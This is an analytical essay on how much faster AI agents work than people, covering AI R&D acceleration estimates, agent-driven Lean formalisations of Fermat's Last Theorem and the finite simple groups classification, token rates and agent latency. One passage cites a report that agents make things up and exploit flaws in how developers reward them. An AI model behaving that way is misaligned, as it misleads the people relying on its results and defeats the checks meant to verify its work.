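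Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% had taken no human time and the rest as much as before, the speed-up would have been 1/0.88, or 1.14 times. But the 88% could include both changes a person mostly wrote and changes that needed one sentence of guidance, so the figure can't show how much time people saved.

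A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next models. That is compatible with people taking part in most changes, but harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration.

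Evidence from Anthropic suggests that human supervision has not yet stopped the gains from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If the time people need for steering were already the main limit, the gains should have begun to level off. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

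### Which limit applies to which work

A person's bit rate matters most when the agent can't predict exactly what they want, but they can tell at a glance whether they got it. An illustrator, for example, may care exactly where each line goes. Specifying one point on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about 20 bits, so a sketch with 200 freely chosen points takes 4,000 bits, or nearly seven minutes at ten bits per second. The illustrator will notice a misplaced line in a second or two. A faster way to express the intended shape would help, and a pen already works better than words for this.

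When agents produce long contracts, surveys of research or code with few tests, the limit is how much of the result a person can take in. The request is short, but a fault could be anywhere in the result. Ashby's law applies most strongly in these cases, because a supervisor who can't tell a good page from a bad one can't correct it. Better summaries help only if they include the faults. Tests help more, because they can check every line and let one person direct more agents without reading more.

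Judgement, rather than reading speed, limits people when their options are few and easy to read but hard to compare. A research director might read five proposals in ten minutes but not find out for a year whether the chosen one was any good. OpenAI reports that its people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. That division of labour may not last, because the experiments with doctors suggest that people sometimes keep making the final decision after the AI has become better at it.

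What limits a job can also change as the tools improve. If good tests cut the programmer's four hours of review to ten minutes, the feature takes less than 15 minutes of their time. They might then spend a week talking to customers to find out whether anyone wants it.

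## Formal proof as one tool in human and AI hands

People who direct AI agents spend much of that time finding mistakes. Mathematicians can leave most of that search to a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof. People used proof checkers for decades before AI models did, so we can use formal proof to test unusually directly whether an AI gets more from the same tool than a person does.

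### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. A textbook may say that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even. In Lean, the user first has to define "even", for instance by saying that a number a is even if a = r + r for some whole number r. Given a = r + r and b = s + s, they must then find a number whose double is a + b. That number is r + s, because

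a + b = (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

Lean has commands that automatically find routine steps like this rearrangement. The kernel checks what the commands produce, so a faulty command can waste time but cannot add a false step to a proof.

After a proof passes the check, people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended and whether the kernel works. The security firm Trail of Bits found a bug that let a bogus proof pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Running a second, separately written checker makes such a bug less likely to go unnoticed.

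### Why people formalise slowly

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, but it relies on a large earlier literature. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, puts the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026). He has talked since 2017 of formalising the theorem, which means translating its proof into Lean.

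A mathematician writing for colleagues can skip steps and cite older results. Someone writing in Lean has to fill in those steps and prove those results, unless they are already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib had grown to 2.25 million lines in eight and a half years, but it lacked many of the objects that the proof of Fermat's theorem needs. Defining such objects can be harder than proving things about them. Defining the natural numbers takes a couple of lines, but defining a Riemannian manifold, a kind of curved space, took many months of thought, experiment and review. Lean and Mathlib also keep changing, so people have to maintain their code until the project ends.

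Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds Buzzard's project from October 2024 to September 2029. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* describes it as an open-source project with many authors, following a modern route planned almost entirely by the mathematician Richard Taylor. When Buzzard wrote the proposal in 2023, formalisation projects typically covered a few hundred pages at most, so he promised only to deduce the theorem from results known by the 1980s.

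In April 2026 Buzzard still saw no path to a full proof by 2029. He had asked an AI model to define Hilbert modular forms, which his proof needs. Its first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. He challenged AI developers to formalise Mazur's theorem, which every known proof of Fermat's theorem uses. The proof of Mazur's theorem takes up a 150-page paper.

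### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's agents began their successful run on 7 August 2026 and finished on the evening of 17 August. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that one researcher and dozens of agents produced 13 million lines of Lean, using about six billion output tokens. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, had helped design Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can see which are ready to prove. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents' attempts failed before they had this platform.

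The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that on the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument. They finished the part they needed that evening. People set priorities and offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

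Anthropic then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and ran two outside checking tools, one of which uses a separately written kernel. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran one of the tools. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he confirms that the proof checks out and adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about Fermat's theorem from it. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound. He was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages from end to end.

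The agents did not do everything Buzzard had promised. They proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and Anthropic published the code without comments. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations made elsewhere. Buzzard's project aims to add general definitions to Mathlib and to create a document that helps people explore the modern proof. The agents were therefore faster partly because they left out work that people wanted done. AI can help with that kind of work too, as Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* shows. In November 2026 the company released a reusable library covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

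### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

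In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a Lean user called it hopeless to get people to formalise a proof as long as that of the Enormous Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. The user thought the task would suit AI, though, because the arguments need less machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians formalised the proof two years later by directing dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small errors in the published record and 34 noteworthy departures from it that the team had to resolve. It also produced a new result in group theory.

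People contributed more to this formalization than to Anthropic's run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. The team gave the agents a blueprint of the proof at the start.

### Pages a day

Pages of the original proof are a better unit than lines of code for comparing such projects, because the number of lines per page varies enormously. The best human comparison for Axiom is the formalisation of Walter Feit and John Thompson's odd-order theorem, an early step in the classification. Georges Gonthier and 14 colleagues finished it in 2012, after six years, using a proof checker called Coq.

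| Project | Original pages | Time | Pages a day | Lines of code per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem (Gonthier's team) | 255 | 6 years | 0.12 | 590 |
| Combinatorics textbook (Meta's agents) | 700 | 1 week | 100 | 190 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic's agents) | 2,000–3,000 | 11 days | 180–270 | 4,300–6,500 |
| Classification (Axiom's agents) | 15,000 | 24 days | 625 | 2,900 |

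Axiom's agents covered about 5,400 times as many pages a day as Gonthier's team. Slow human reading and typing explain little of this difference. At 400 words a page and 238 words a minute, someone could read 2,500 pages of ordinary prose in 70 hours. A later run by Anthropic proved Fermat's theorem in about 1.9 million lines. At 40 characters a line, an advanced typist could copy them in about 2,100 hours, or one working year. Formalisers spend most of their time understanding the mathematics, filling in missing steps and designing definitions, and the ten-bit measure of behaviour leaves out this work.

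### Why the agents were faster

If Axiom ran 50 agents at a time, it had 3.3 times as many workers as Gonthier's team. Agents can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which gives another factor of 4.2. Together these explain a factor of 14, leaving a factor of nearly 400 for everything else.

That 400 doesn't measure how much faster an agent thinks, because Gonthier's team had to build much of the library it needed and many of its members had other jobs. Axiom's agents had Mathlib and a blueprint, and could follow arguments that mathematicians had spent decades refining. Anthropic's agents likewise followed a published exposition of Wiles's proof, and adapted 106 files from two human-led projects, one of them Buzzard's.

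The agents' knowledge of the literature was probably a large advantage. A person reading Mathlib at 500 lines an hour, the pace at which code reviewers work well, would need 4,500 hours. A language model has learned much of the library and of published mathematics before the project starts. In the notes reproduced in Anthropic, the agents refer from memory to particular propositions by Wiles and Ribet. Their memory was imperfect, but they could test it. One agent misremembered a number as 1, noticed that a formula gave an inconsistent result, and worked out that it was 2.

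The AI projects were not obviously more expensive than Buzzard's. Anthropic's six billion output tokens would have cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That estimate leaves out the cost of staff and of the text the agents read, which could add a lot. Buzzard received £1 million for five years. But more money would not have let him finish in 11 days, because he expected most contributors to need at least a doctoral student's knowledge of number theory. A company that can afford the computing power can start another copy of a trained agent almost immediately.

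Anthropic's later run used many more copies. A thousand agents with an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, proved Fermat's theorem again in 28.7 hours, without a researcher steering them or the Prove2Me platform. They finished about nine times faster than the earlier run and wrote a third as many tokens. According to Martin, they started with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Because the number of agents, the model and the starting material all changed, it is impossible to tell from this run how much each contributed. Running one, ten and a hundred agents from the same starting point would separate the effect of the number of copies from the other effects.

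Even this faster run would be expensive for an individual. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output alone would cost about $80,000.

### A model's tokens in bits

The thousand agents wrote about two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or 19,400 a second. Each agent averaged about 19 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for Lean. That is about 14 English words a second, or 870 a minute, seven times the speed of an advanced typist. The agents' output includes their reasoning, whereas the typist is only copying text.

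As with typing, the number of bits in a token depends on how well an observer can predict the text. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and all are equally likely, each carries log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. An observer who predicts English at one bit per character would count about four bits per token.

The figure is much lower when measured against the model's own predictions. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token it was almost certain to write conveys almost no information to an observer who has a copy of the model. In 2025 Shenzhi Wang and colleagues measured these probabilities while a model reasoned about mathematics, and found that more than half of the tokens had almost no entropy and only about a fifth had more than roughly one bit. If that fifth averages two bits and the tokens in between average 0.3, the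 overall average is about half a bit.

| What the observer can predict | Bits per token | One agent, bits per second | 1,000 agents, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 | 320 | 320,000 |
| English, at one bit per character | 4 | 80 | 80,000 |
| As much as the model itself | About 0.5 | 10 | 10,000 |

By the strictest count, a single agent works at about the same rate as a typist. The true rate could be lower, because a model often picks at random between equally good wordings, and Zheng and Meister's formula would subtract that randomness as noise. The estimate for the team is in kilobits per second, a rate that a thousand typists together would also reach. As with people, these rates leave out the processing behind each choice, which for a large model may be hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations per token.

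The difference is much larger for reading, since a model can process many tokens at once. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second and four bits per token, it would take in 20,000 bits per second, a thousand times as many as a person reading prose. Xie and Alanwar argue that the rate of human language matches the serial stage of human thought, and that machines have no such limit. Two AI agents therefore have no reason to communicate at a pace that suits people. For a tool that produces a lot of text, such as a search engine or a proof checker with long error messages, reading speed may be the agent's more useful advantage.

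### StarCraft at a human pace

Researchers can use game-playing programs to test whether an AI can do better without acting faster. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II and ranked above 99.8% of active players. They limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, after consulting a professional player. The game's own counter could record each of these as up to three actions, and by that count human professionals can exceed 1,000 a minute in a fight.

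The program's progress during training is the best evidence that its advantage did not come only from how fast it acted. A version that had only learned to imitate recorded human games ranked above 84% of players. The final version, which had also practised against copies of itself and other programs, ranked above 99.8%. This improvement came from the added practice rather than a higher limit on its actions.

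The limit did not make the contest perfectly equal, because people make many redundant clicks, while a program can make nearly every action useful and place it exactly. AlphaStar's better decisions also came partly from practising thousands of times faster than a person could, even though it played at a human pace afterwards. In an earlier stage of the project, each program played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days.

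### Research written for AI readers

People design most tools and documents for human users, so an AI may get less from them than it could. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which AI models answered questions about research. Their accuracy was 72.4% with a conventional paper and 93.7% with the research in a package made for AI readers, a reduction in wrong answers of more than three quarters.

These figures compare two formats for the same kind of reader, so they don't show how much people would gain from the package. A person might also answer better with fuller records, but would need time to read them. A model that can take in thousands of tokens a second needs little time for an extra 50 pages. The result suggests that comparing people and AI on tools built for people may understate what AI could do with tools built for it.

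Zheng and Meister make a similar forecast about roads. Engineers designed today's junctions and signals for drivers who think at ten bits per second. Once people no longer drive, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits per second, and people would have to stay off them. The estimate for a single agent shows that a machine can have an advantage without producing kilobits of output. Self-driving cars could still take in far more of a junction at once than a person can and agree on who goes first in a fraction of a second.

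### The argument for a faster core reasoner

A simple formula shows why a faster mind could gain more from the same improvement in a tool. Suppose a job takes n decisions, each decision takes the core reasoner a time d, and the tool then takes a time τ to respond. If k copies can share the work evenly, the whole job takes

T = n(d + τ)/k

When a tool takes time τ to answer and its user takes time d to make each decision, making the tool almost instant speeds up the job by a factor of about 1 + τ/d. If a proof checker needs 60 seconds for each answer, making it instant speeds up the work of a person who spends ten minutes on each decision by a factor of 1 + 60/600, or 1.1. For an AI that decides in six seconds, the factor is 1 + 60/6, or 11.

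Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass people, and each changes a different part of the formula. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so d is smaller. A collective superintelligence joins many smaller minds into a system that performs far better than any existing one, so k is larger. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. It might need fewer decisions, which reduces n, or solve problems that no number of people could.

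These advantages multiply. If the tool's delay is negligible, a reasoner that decides ten times faster, runs in ten copies and needs half as many decisions finishes 200 times faster. AI developers can also replace the reasoner with a better one, whereas human brains stay much the same while tools improve.

The formalisations fit this argument well. People and agents used the same kind of checker, and the agents completed in weeks work that people had expected to take many years or had not attempted. AlphaStar adds evidence that better decisions matter even when speed is limited. But none of these cases tested one part of the formula with the others held constant, and the AI projects also depended on human plans, libraries and proofs. The formalisations support the claim that AI systems can get far more from a proof checker than people can, but they don't show that a faster mind is the main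 reason.

The formula also implies a limit, because τ takes up a larger share of the total time as d shrinks. An agent that decides in six seconds but waits a minute for each check spends 91% of its time waiting.

### Work without a checker

A checker lets agents make many mistakes without losing much time. Suppose an agent proves a lemma in one of every hundred attempts, and each attempt takes two minutes to write and check. On average, it will have a proof in 200 minutes. If a mathematician had to spend half an hour reading each attempt instead, finding a correct one would take an average of 50 hours of their time.

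Checking also prevents small errors from accumulating in a long project. If agents got each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof right 99.9% of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be about one in seven trillion. Mathematics written by people is more reliable than this calculation suggests because people can repair most mistakes, as Axiom's list of mostly minor errors shows. An unchecked project of this size would still need many repairs, and someone would first have to find the errors.

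Another advantage of Fermat's theorem is that a person can read the final statement in a few seconds. The agents could use narrow or clumsy intermediate definitions without weakening the result, as long as the last line stated the theorem and the kernel accepted the proof. Someone developing a new theory has no fixed final statement to prove. Lean can check that a definition is well formed but not that it captures what its author meant, so Buzzard had to judge the AI's attempts at Hilbert modular forms himself.

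Most work is even further from having an automatic checker. No program can confirm that a history book is fair, or that a company has chosen the right product. An AI can produce a hundred plans for either in the time a person needs for one, but someone has to compare them. A second AI could compare them, which would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that agents still make things up and exploit flaws in how developers reward them. If work is tested only by whether a reader finds it convincing, faster agents could produce convincing errors more quickly.

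In other fields a reliable test exists but takes a long time. If researchers spend a month designing a drug trial that lasts two years, an AI that designed it in an hour would shorten the project from 25 months to 24. The AI might gain much more by choosing a better drug to test, but that would be an advantage of quality rather than speed.

Software falls in between, because automated tests catch many faults but miss others. Even in mathematics, people still check for qualities that a kernel cannot test. The Next Web reports that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and that about 3,000 proposed changes were open when Anthropic published its proof. Volunteers have to decide whether each change is general, readable and worth maintaining. Agents can write a million lines of correct Lean in a day, but one reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need a working year to get through them.

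## Where language-model agents are slow

An agent with a fast model can spend most of its time waiting for a proof checker, and other tools cause similar delays. The model also adds delays because it writes one token at a time and makes mistakes that someone has to find and fix. Researchers have measured these delays mostly on software tasks.

### One software repair

Suppose the customers of an online shop complain that a discount code takes 10% off twice. A programmer passes the complaint to an agent.

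1. The agent searches the code for the word "discount".
2. It opens two of the files it found.
3. It works out what is wrong and changes one of them.
4. It runs the shop's tests, which take a minute, and one test fails.
5. It reads the error message and opens the file that calculates tax.
6. It changes that file too.
7. It runs the tests again, and they all pass.
8. It tells the programmer what it changed.

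Every step starts with a model call, and all but the last then use a tool. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median model call took about five seconds and the median tool call 0.3 seconds. At those speeds, the eight model calls in the repair take 40 seconds and the searching, reading and editing take 1.5. The two test runs take another 120, which brings the total to about 162 seconds. A model ten times faster would reduce that to 126 seconds, while tests ten times faster would reduce it to 54.

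In the recorded sessions, only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the time spent in tools.

Other measurements give very different shares. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (May 2026) found that the model took 71 to 98% of the running time on a range of benchmarks. At the extreme, *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that agents solving short programming exercises spent almost no time running tools, because the code they wrote ran almost instantly. *SPORK* (2026) covers agents that search the web, and *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers longer programming tasks.

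| Work | Source and date | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises | *JS$^2$*, November 2026 | 0.1% |
| Software tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, May 2026 | 18% |
| Software tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | 35% |
| Searching and browsing the web | *SPORK*, July 2026 | 37% |
| Long programming sessions | Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | 4–74%, mean 24% |
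| Developers' everyday requests | Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | 60% |

The last figure is probably higher than it would be for programmers in general, because these developers used agents to build and evaluate computer systems, which can involve long experiments. A faster model would raise all of the shares.

### One token after another

A model can read a whole file at once because all of the file's tokens already exist. It has to write one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including the delay before the first token. At those speeds, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take between three and a half and five minutes.

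Speculative decoding reduces this delay. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts m at a time, one pass yields on average

1 + a + a² + … + aᵐ = (1 − aᵐ⁺¹)/(1 − a)

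tokens. With a at 0.8 and m at 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. If drafting a token takes a twentieth as long as a pass of the large model, the text appears about 2.8 times faster. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2022, measured speed-ups of two to three times without any change in what the large model would write.

The method uses computing power on tokens that are then rejected, and it helps less on a busy server. *JS$^2$* found that as more agents ran at once, the main delay shifted from writing tokens to waiting in a queue for the model. Even on an idle server, writing tokens 2.8 times faster would shorten the 162-second repair only to about 136 seconds.

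### Waiting for tools

Agents can save time by calling several tools in one turn. In the repair, the agent opened two files together and waited only for the slower one. Yu and colleagues write the time for a whole task as

T = Σ (model time + longest tool time)

where the sum runs over the turns. The formula shows why parallel calls help so little, because the saving is confined to a single turn and few turns contain more than one call. In 212 published records of long programming sessions, the average session spent 9,315 seconds in tools, and parallel calls saved only 54. *SPORK* puts the share of tool calls that could run alongside the previous one at 15 to 25% on two common benchmarks.

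Yu's team tried to save time across turns. While one tool runs, a small model predicts the agent's next action and starts it in a private copy of the files. The system uses the result only if the agent then requests exactly that action and nothing the action depended on has changed. In the repair, the tests could start as soon as each edit was in place, without waiting five seconds for the agent to request them, which would save about ten seconds in total. The second test run still couldn't start before the second edit. The system never predicts edits, because their content depends on what the agent has just read.

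The method made agents 1.31 times faster on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks without changing the share of tasks they solved. Tools took 35% of the time, so by Amdahl's law, hiding all of that time would have made the agents at most 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54, times faster. On the long sessions, the speedup ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 times and was largest where tools took 74% of the time. The system needed two extra models and could use only 42% of the guessed actions.

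### A working memory that fills up

A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context window, which serves as its working memory. The window holds far more than the four or so chunks a person can keep in mind. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median model call took in about 119,000 tokens from earlier in the session and added 214.

A model may fail to use information in its context window. In February 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models by hiding a fact in a long text and asking a question that shared few words with it. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 99% correctly with short texts and 70% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models can handle much longer texts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored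 76% on a test with eight similar passages hidden in a million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18.5%. The length at which models become unreliable has therefore been rising quickly. However, an agent also has to notice when an old detail matters, even if no question points to it.

Agents also write more slowly when the context is long. Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens a second with short contexts to 29 with contexts of about 185,000 tokens, although speed varied widely at every length.

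They are also expensive, because the model has to go back over the whole context at every turn. If each turn adds b tokens, then over n turns the model takes in

b + 2b + … + nb = bn(n + 1)/2

At 1,800 tokens a turn, close to the average in Zhu's data, a session of 100 turns contains 180,000 tokens, but the model takes in nine million because its input on each turn includes all the earlier text. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for this repeated text, but it still made up 59.5% of the cost of the sessions, while the models' output made up 11%.

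Agents can shorten the context by replacing it with a summary. Doing so halfway through the 100 turns would roughly halve the nine million tokens. About 10% of the recorded sessions included at least one such summary, usually made in the middle of a request. However, a summary may leave out something the agent will need, such as the fact that it already tried and rejected a fix, and the agent may then try that fix again. Notes in a separate file preserve more detail, but the agent has to recognise when one is worth opening, as a person with thousands of notes does.

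### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time. A small improvement in each step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. In the shop repair, the first edit was incomplete, but the tests exposed the problem and the agent fixed it. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes those, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1% and 100 steps succeed 90% of the time. The two test runs took three quarters of the repair time. Without them, the agent would have finished much faster but handed over a broken shop.

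Errors can also make later errors more likely. In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained earlier ones, although models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

Where a step has one right answer, an agent can ask the model several times and take a vote. Suppose it keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. Even if all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the wrong one wins is

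1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

If the model is right 99% of the time on each step and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about one in a million, so 100 steps would succeed 99.99% of the time. Each step would need at least three calls to the model instead of one. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to complete more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without an error. They used a small, cheap model, but they gave it the strategy, and each position had one correct move. Two good repairs of the same program may look different, which makes them hard to count as votes for the same answer. Voting also doesn't help when the model misunderstands the task in the same way every time.

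### Many agents at once

How much a team of agents gains over a single agent depends on whether the parts of the task need each other's results. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with similar token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and markets separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. Each action in that task changes the materials available for the next, so little of the work could be divided, and messages between agents used tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

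Anthropic had reported a similar gain for research in June 2025. A lead agent that sent others to search in parallel did 90% better on the company's internal test than a single agent. Such teams used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four), so some of the gain probably came from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work.

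Programming results are mixed. *WybeCoder* (March 2026) tested agents that write programs together with proofs that they work. Splitting a problem into smaller goals for several agents helped with Gemini 3, but did worse than a single sequence of attempts with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (April 2026) compared ways of spending the same number of tokens on competitive programming problems. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and improving one answer scored about 0.49, and separate attempts in parallel scored about 0.45. Only attempts made in sequence can build on earlier ones. However, the parallel attempts finished sooner, and combining the two methods gave the best scores.

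These studies used models from 2025 or shortly after, and newer ones may delegate better. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours show how far a task can be divided when each part has a precise statement and a checker. Still, *SquidAgent* (October 2026) noted that parallel systems often fall short of the expected speed-up and can be slower than one agent. It proposes estimating how many tokens splitting each layer of a task would use, and splitting only where that is worthwhile.

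Agents can share everything they know about a task almost immediately, which gives them a large advantage over human teams. A context of 100,000 tokens contains about 75,000 words. A new colleague reading 238 words a minute would need more than five hours to get through it, but a new agent can start from a copy within seconds.

Agents that share a context still need a clear division of work. Anthropic described one agent studying the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains, because the lead agent's instructions were too vague. Mistakes can also spread. Kim's team estimated that agents working without contact amplified errors 17-fold compared with a single agent, while a coordinator that checked their results limited this to about fourfold.

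Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a weaker check than a second person with different training. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand copies' estimates is no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates.

### How fast AI research is getting

AI research combines all these kinds of work with experiments that can use thousands of chips. The best evidence on its overall speed is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

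Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work.

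If research were a fixed amount of work, Amdahl's law would give the largest share that could still be done at the old speed. That share would be half if overall speed doubled, 77% at the lower end of METR's plausible range (a 1.3-fold speedup), and a third at the upper end (a threefold speedup). These are only upper limits, because very different situations can produce the same doubling.

| Share of the work that AI sped up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole | Ceiling |
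|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | None |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 56% | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, better AI could keep speeding up research for a long time. In the last row, it could add no more speed until someone shortened the experiments or stopped leaving decisions to humans. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, which counts against the last two rows. Outsiders can't check this because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

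Human decisions are one possible cause of the slowness. Zhu and colleagues found that coding agents spent 64% of session time waiting for the person, even with each wait capped at an hour. The developers may have been doing other useful work in the meantime, so this doesn't mean that removing the waits would nearly triple their output.

Computing power is another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats it as an input that extra labour can partly replace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which researchers find better algorithms is

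progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Companies make progress by training on more chips as well as by improving algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Without more computing power for experiments, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report, though METR's 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge such gains.

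The square root makes a large difference to the forecast. With the same computing power, a hundred times more labour would bring ten times more progress, and there would be no limit to the gains from adding labour. Under Amdahl's law, experiments that nobody can speed up would limit those gains.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the doubling came from labour. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In this model, labour would have had to grow about 3.5 times to double progress on its own, but only to double if computing power for experiments had doubled too. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for growth in computing power for experiments brings AI's share of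 the acceleration below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out an effect from computing power for experiments.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to improve itself, but with losses that grow as companies add more agents. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written earlier in 2026, he predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

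Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a lower error isn't always more useful. He recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his own job. METR's estimate can't settle this point because it covers well-specified tasks, where Lambert would also expect agents to do well.

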